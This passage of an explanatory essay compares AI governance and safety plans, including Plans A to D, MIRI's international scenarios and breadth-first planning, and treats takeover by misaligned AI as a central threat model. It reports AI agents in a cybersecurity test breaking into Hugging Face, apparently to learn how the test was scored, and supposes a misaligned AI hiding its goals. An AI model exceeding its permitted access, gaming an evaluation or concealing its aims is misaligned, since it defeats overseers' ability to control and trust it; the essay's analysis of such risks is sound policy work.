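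Pausing earlier would reduce the danger from current models, but it would use up the lead while the models are less able to help. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk in the second step for this reason. They still think the most likely result of Plan C may be a takeover by misaligned AI. In Plan D, the safety team cannot stop the company from training stronger models, so the team may have to finish its most basic work using models that a more careful company would not yet have built.

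Plan C also includes ways of moving to a safer plan. The company could have its models design better methods for verifying an international agreement, or demonstrate dangers that would persuade governments to act. The draft considers whether the company should stop improving its models, let competitors overtake it and give them its safety research. The draft says that no chief executive is likely to agree to this, and that competitors might not use the research.

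### Four international situations

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they describe four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate each response on four risks: loss of control of AI, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and lasting bad government such as a global dictatorship.

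| Scenario | What it needs | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Shared belief in the danger, and control over specialised chips | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | A lasting US lead, alignment solved in time, and no war or abuse of power | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Governments that stay out, and defences that keep up with new weapons | High | High | Medium | Medium |
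| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals able to see and damage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The Off Switch is the technical and legal machinery for stopping AI development, and a Halt is the decision to use it. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who oppose a Halt should want the machinery, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

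A US National Project has to overcome more challenges. Barnett and Scher list seven, including staying ahead of other countries, keeping the technology from terrorists, and turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage. If the project had an independent 80 percent chance of overcoming each one, it would overcome all seven only 21 percent of the time.

The Threat of Sabotage scenario needs security strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. Frontier training now uses many thousands of chips, which makes projects easy to find, but that could change. Barnett and Scher have not seen a credible account of how Light-Touch, the scenario closest to today's situation, could last. They expect governments to step in as AI becomes important to their armies and economies.

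The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and the scenario they favour gets the best ones. They concede that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. The research needed before development could safely resume might take decades. They also list research questions for the three scenarios they consider too dangerous, including how to move from each into a safer one. That makes their work useful to people who think a halt is unlikely.

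### Breadth-first plans

A *depth-first* plan for AI safety sets out one path in detail. Google's safety plan of April 2025, for example, depends on at least eight conditions. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the plan would have a 43 percent chance of working.

A *breadth-first* plan combines measures that depend on different conditions, so that some still work when others fail. Suppose a plan has three independent measures, each with a 60 percent chance of working, and any one of them would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The plan has a 94 percent chance of succeeding. If it needed all three to work, its chance would be only 22 percent.

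The advantage shrinks if the measures share a weakness. Suppose all three also work only if people can read an AI's reasoning, and there is a 70 percent chance that they can. The chance that at least one works is then only 66 percent. Google's plan has some breadth because it includes measures to keep AI models from acquiring harmful goals and measures to limit the damage if they do. A planner should check whether the same deception by a model could defeat both kinds of measures.

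Planning for several scenarios leaves less effort for the details of each, and three measures that each get a third of the staff may all be too weak to work. Separate plans are probably most useful for the first questions that would change what to do, such as whether governments cooperate. Planning separately for every combination of later events would soon become unmanageable.

### *AI 2040*: one path in detail

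*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a depth-first plan from AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects to happen. In the story, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

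The plan has four principles: buy time, publish all AI research, spread AI widely, and keep the process reversible. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the main steps:

1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. They take joint control of new chips, locate about 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move these to data centres that both countries can inspect.
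2. In the early 2030s, both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same pace.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at the level of the best human experts. They keep these AI systems in guarded data centres and use them for research on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.
4. Around 2040, if the research has succeeded, they allow superintelligence. If it has not, the pause can continue.

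The paper does not recommend a much longer delay, because arms agreements often collapse. Alexander cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia as examples. A secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips might also become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may eventually need so little equipment that inspectors could not find it.

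The plan requires the process to be reversible because the delay itself creates a danger. Kokotajlo points out that the world's computing power would keep growing while the agreement lasted. If the agreement then broke down, the race could resume with 10 or even 100 times as much as before. The plan therefore lets each side destroy the data centres built since the agreement, which would return the world roughly to where it started.

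Kokotajlo still gives a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, and in July 2026 he expected overall that people would not solve these problems in time. If Plan A has a 10 percent chance of being adopted, a planner who prepared only for it would have a 90 percent chance of having the wrong plan. Greenblatt replies that weaker versions would still help and could lead to better ones. The authors also sketch other paths, including Plans B, C and D and a complete shutdown called Plan S. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

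The plan also depends on which kind of AGI arrives. A commenter on a discussion page for the AI Futures Project scenario argued that researchers might discover a much more efficient learning algorithm. Superintelligence could then run on modest hardware, so controlling large data centres would not prevent it. The worry applies especially to brain-like AGI. A machine using 1,000 times as much power as a human brain would need only about 20 kilowatts, which is easy to hide.

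The commenter wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, the opposite of Plan A's second principle. Kokotajlo agreed that this would have some benefits but feared it would leave the public less able to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew the algorithm, each could run it in secret. Plan A is meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but the objection remains strong for anyone who shares Byrnes's credences, so the exact weights matter on this question.

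### If AI turns out to be a normal technology

Some people expect AI to remain a normal technology that changes the economy gradually, as electricity did. In that world, slowing AI down would delay new medicines and other benefits, and would give governments new powers for no good reason. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the technology writer Ramez Naam, who calls the plan's proposals "profoundly authoritarian" regardless of intent. Mowshowitz takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, and agrees that it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

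Larsen replied to one critic that the plan does not begin with a pause. It lets AI improve quickly until it matches top human experts, and the authors expect extraordinary economic growth along the way. If AI never became that capable, the pause would never start, but the inspections, chip controls and publication rules would still start in the late 2020s.

If AI brings only a few useful inventions in the 2040s, people would still bear the downsides of Plan A. Alexander is therefore too quick to say that in this case he is wrong about everything and the choice hardly matters. How much it matters depends on how bad the downsides are. Suppose that Plan A would cut the risk of takeover by 26 percentage points if superintelligence were coming, as on Greenblatt's figures, and that its downsides in a normal world would be as bad as 2 points of takeover risk. The plan is then worth adopting if superintelligence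 has more than a 7 percent chance. If the downsides were as bad as 10 points, the threshold would be 28 percent.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, does not know which of the two worlds he is in. He favours work that would be useful in both, such as secure hardware, protection against pandemics and more reliable public information. Mowshowitz agrees this work is good but thinks it would not be nearly enough against superintelligence.

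Buterin also suggests that the two sides promise now to consider a slowdown if certain triggers are reached, such as unemployment passing 25 percent or AI contributing to an extreme pandemic. People who expect AI to be a normal technology could accept this because they think the triggers will never be reached. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction.

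People can also disagree about whether an event counts as a trigger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some people may see this as the start of a loss of control, others as a security failure that engineers can fix. Kokotajlo worries about relying on fixes because a capable, misaligned AI might hide its goals until nobody could stop it. A useful trigger would have to describe the event precisely, for example "AI agents break into an outside organisation without instructions from a person".

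Unemployment of 25 percent might also come too late, because the equipment for verifying an agreement would take one to two years to develop. Governments could pay for that equipment now and decide later whether to use it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and expects it to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If AI proves normal, governments would lose less on this equipment than on any other part of Plan A, and having it ready would let them carry out the rest of the plan sooner. Barnett and Scher make a similar argument for building an Off Switch before anyone agrees on a halt.

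### Government plans for an AI crisis

A government can prepare for a crisis without deciding which of these views is right. In RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd argue that American officials should plan in this way for an international crisis driven by AI, much as defence planners prepare for wars they do not expect.

A plan for a rival's sudden breakthrough, or for AI agents that escape their developer's control, would specify who is in charge, which data centres the government may shut and how officials would contact their counterparts abroad. Writing and rehearsing it would be less disruptive than slowing AI down, because it would take staff time but would not delay any technology. Most of the work would be wasted if AI remained a normal technology, although many of the same arrangements would help in an ordinary cyberattack.

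The measures governments had adopted by July 2026 dealt mainly with narrower dangers. According to *the current bottleneck is political will*, the US government responded to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had raised alarm about cyberattacks, with an executive order that did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The European Union was due to start enforcing its code of practice for AI developers on 2 August. The United States still did not require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, although its AI action plan had mentioned the measure.

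AI companies also had unused options. When SaferAI rated their safety practices, Anthropic scored highest, at 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among its competitors would have scored 59 percent.

### Sorting the measures

The table sorts the main proposals by how they perform across these scenarios. The classification is a judgement, and some measures could move to another category if their details changed.

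| Measure | Type | Where it helps | Where it is of little use or does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who understand AI, and protection for whistleblowers | General | Nearly every scenario | Little harm anywhere |
| DNA screening and stronger cyber defences | General | Misuse in any scenario, including normal technology | Do not stop a superintelligence |
| Crisis plans and exercises | General | Any sudden emergency | Little use if change is gradual |
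| Equipment to verify an agreement | Dedicated | Plan A, Off Switch and Halt | Little use without an agreement |
| Research on the motives of brain-like AGI | Dedicated | Brain-like AGI | Mostly wasted if AGI is prosaic |
| Preparing to hand research over to AI | Dedicated | Plans C and D | Little use in a long halt |
| Publishing all AI research | Mixed | Plan A, where outsiders can check safety | Gives away the lead that Plan C needs; spreads any dangerous algorithm |
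| Very strong security at AI companies | Mixed | Plan C, US National Project | Prevents the spying on which the Threat of Sabotage relies |
| Weapons for sabotaging rival projects | Mixed | Plan B | Could start a war and make Plan A harder to negotiate |
| Strict limits on computing power for AI research | Mixed | Superintelligence soon | Delays benefits if AI is a normal technology |

Planners can adopt the general measures without settling their disagreements, and Byrnes's remark about weights applies best to these measures. The probabilities affect how much to spend on the dedicated measures, and they can determine whether to take the mixed ones at all. Suppose that publishing all research would cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points in a Plan A world but raise it by 1 point in a Plan C world, and that Plan C has a 40 percent chance. Publishing is then worthwhile only if Plan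 A has more than about a 13 percent chance, which is within Plan A's own estimate of 5 to 20 percent.

Waiting to publish is better here than trying to estimate that probability more precisely, because a company that keeps its research secret can still publish it when an agreement is signed, but can't take it back once it is public. Until then, the company could show its safety research to government inspectors, which would provide some of the scrutiny that Plan A calls for without giving away the company's lead.
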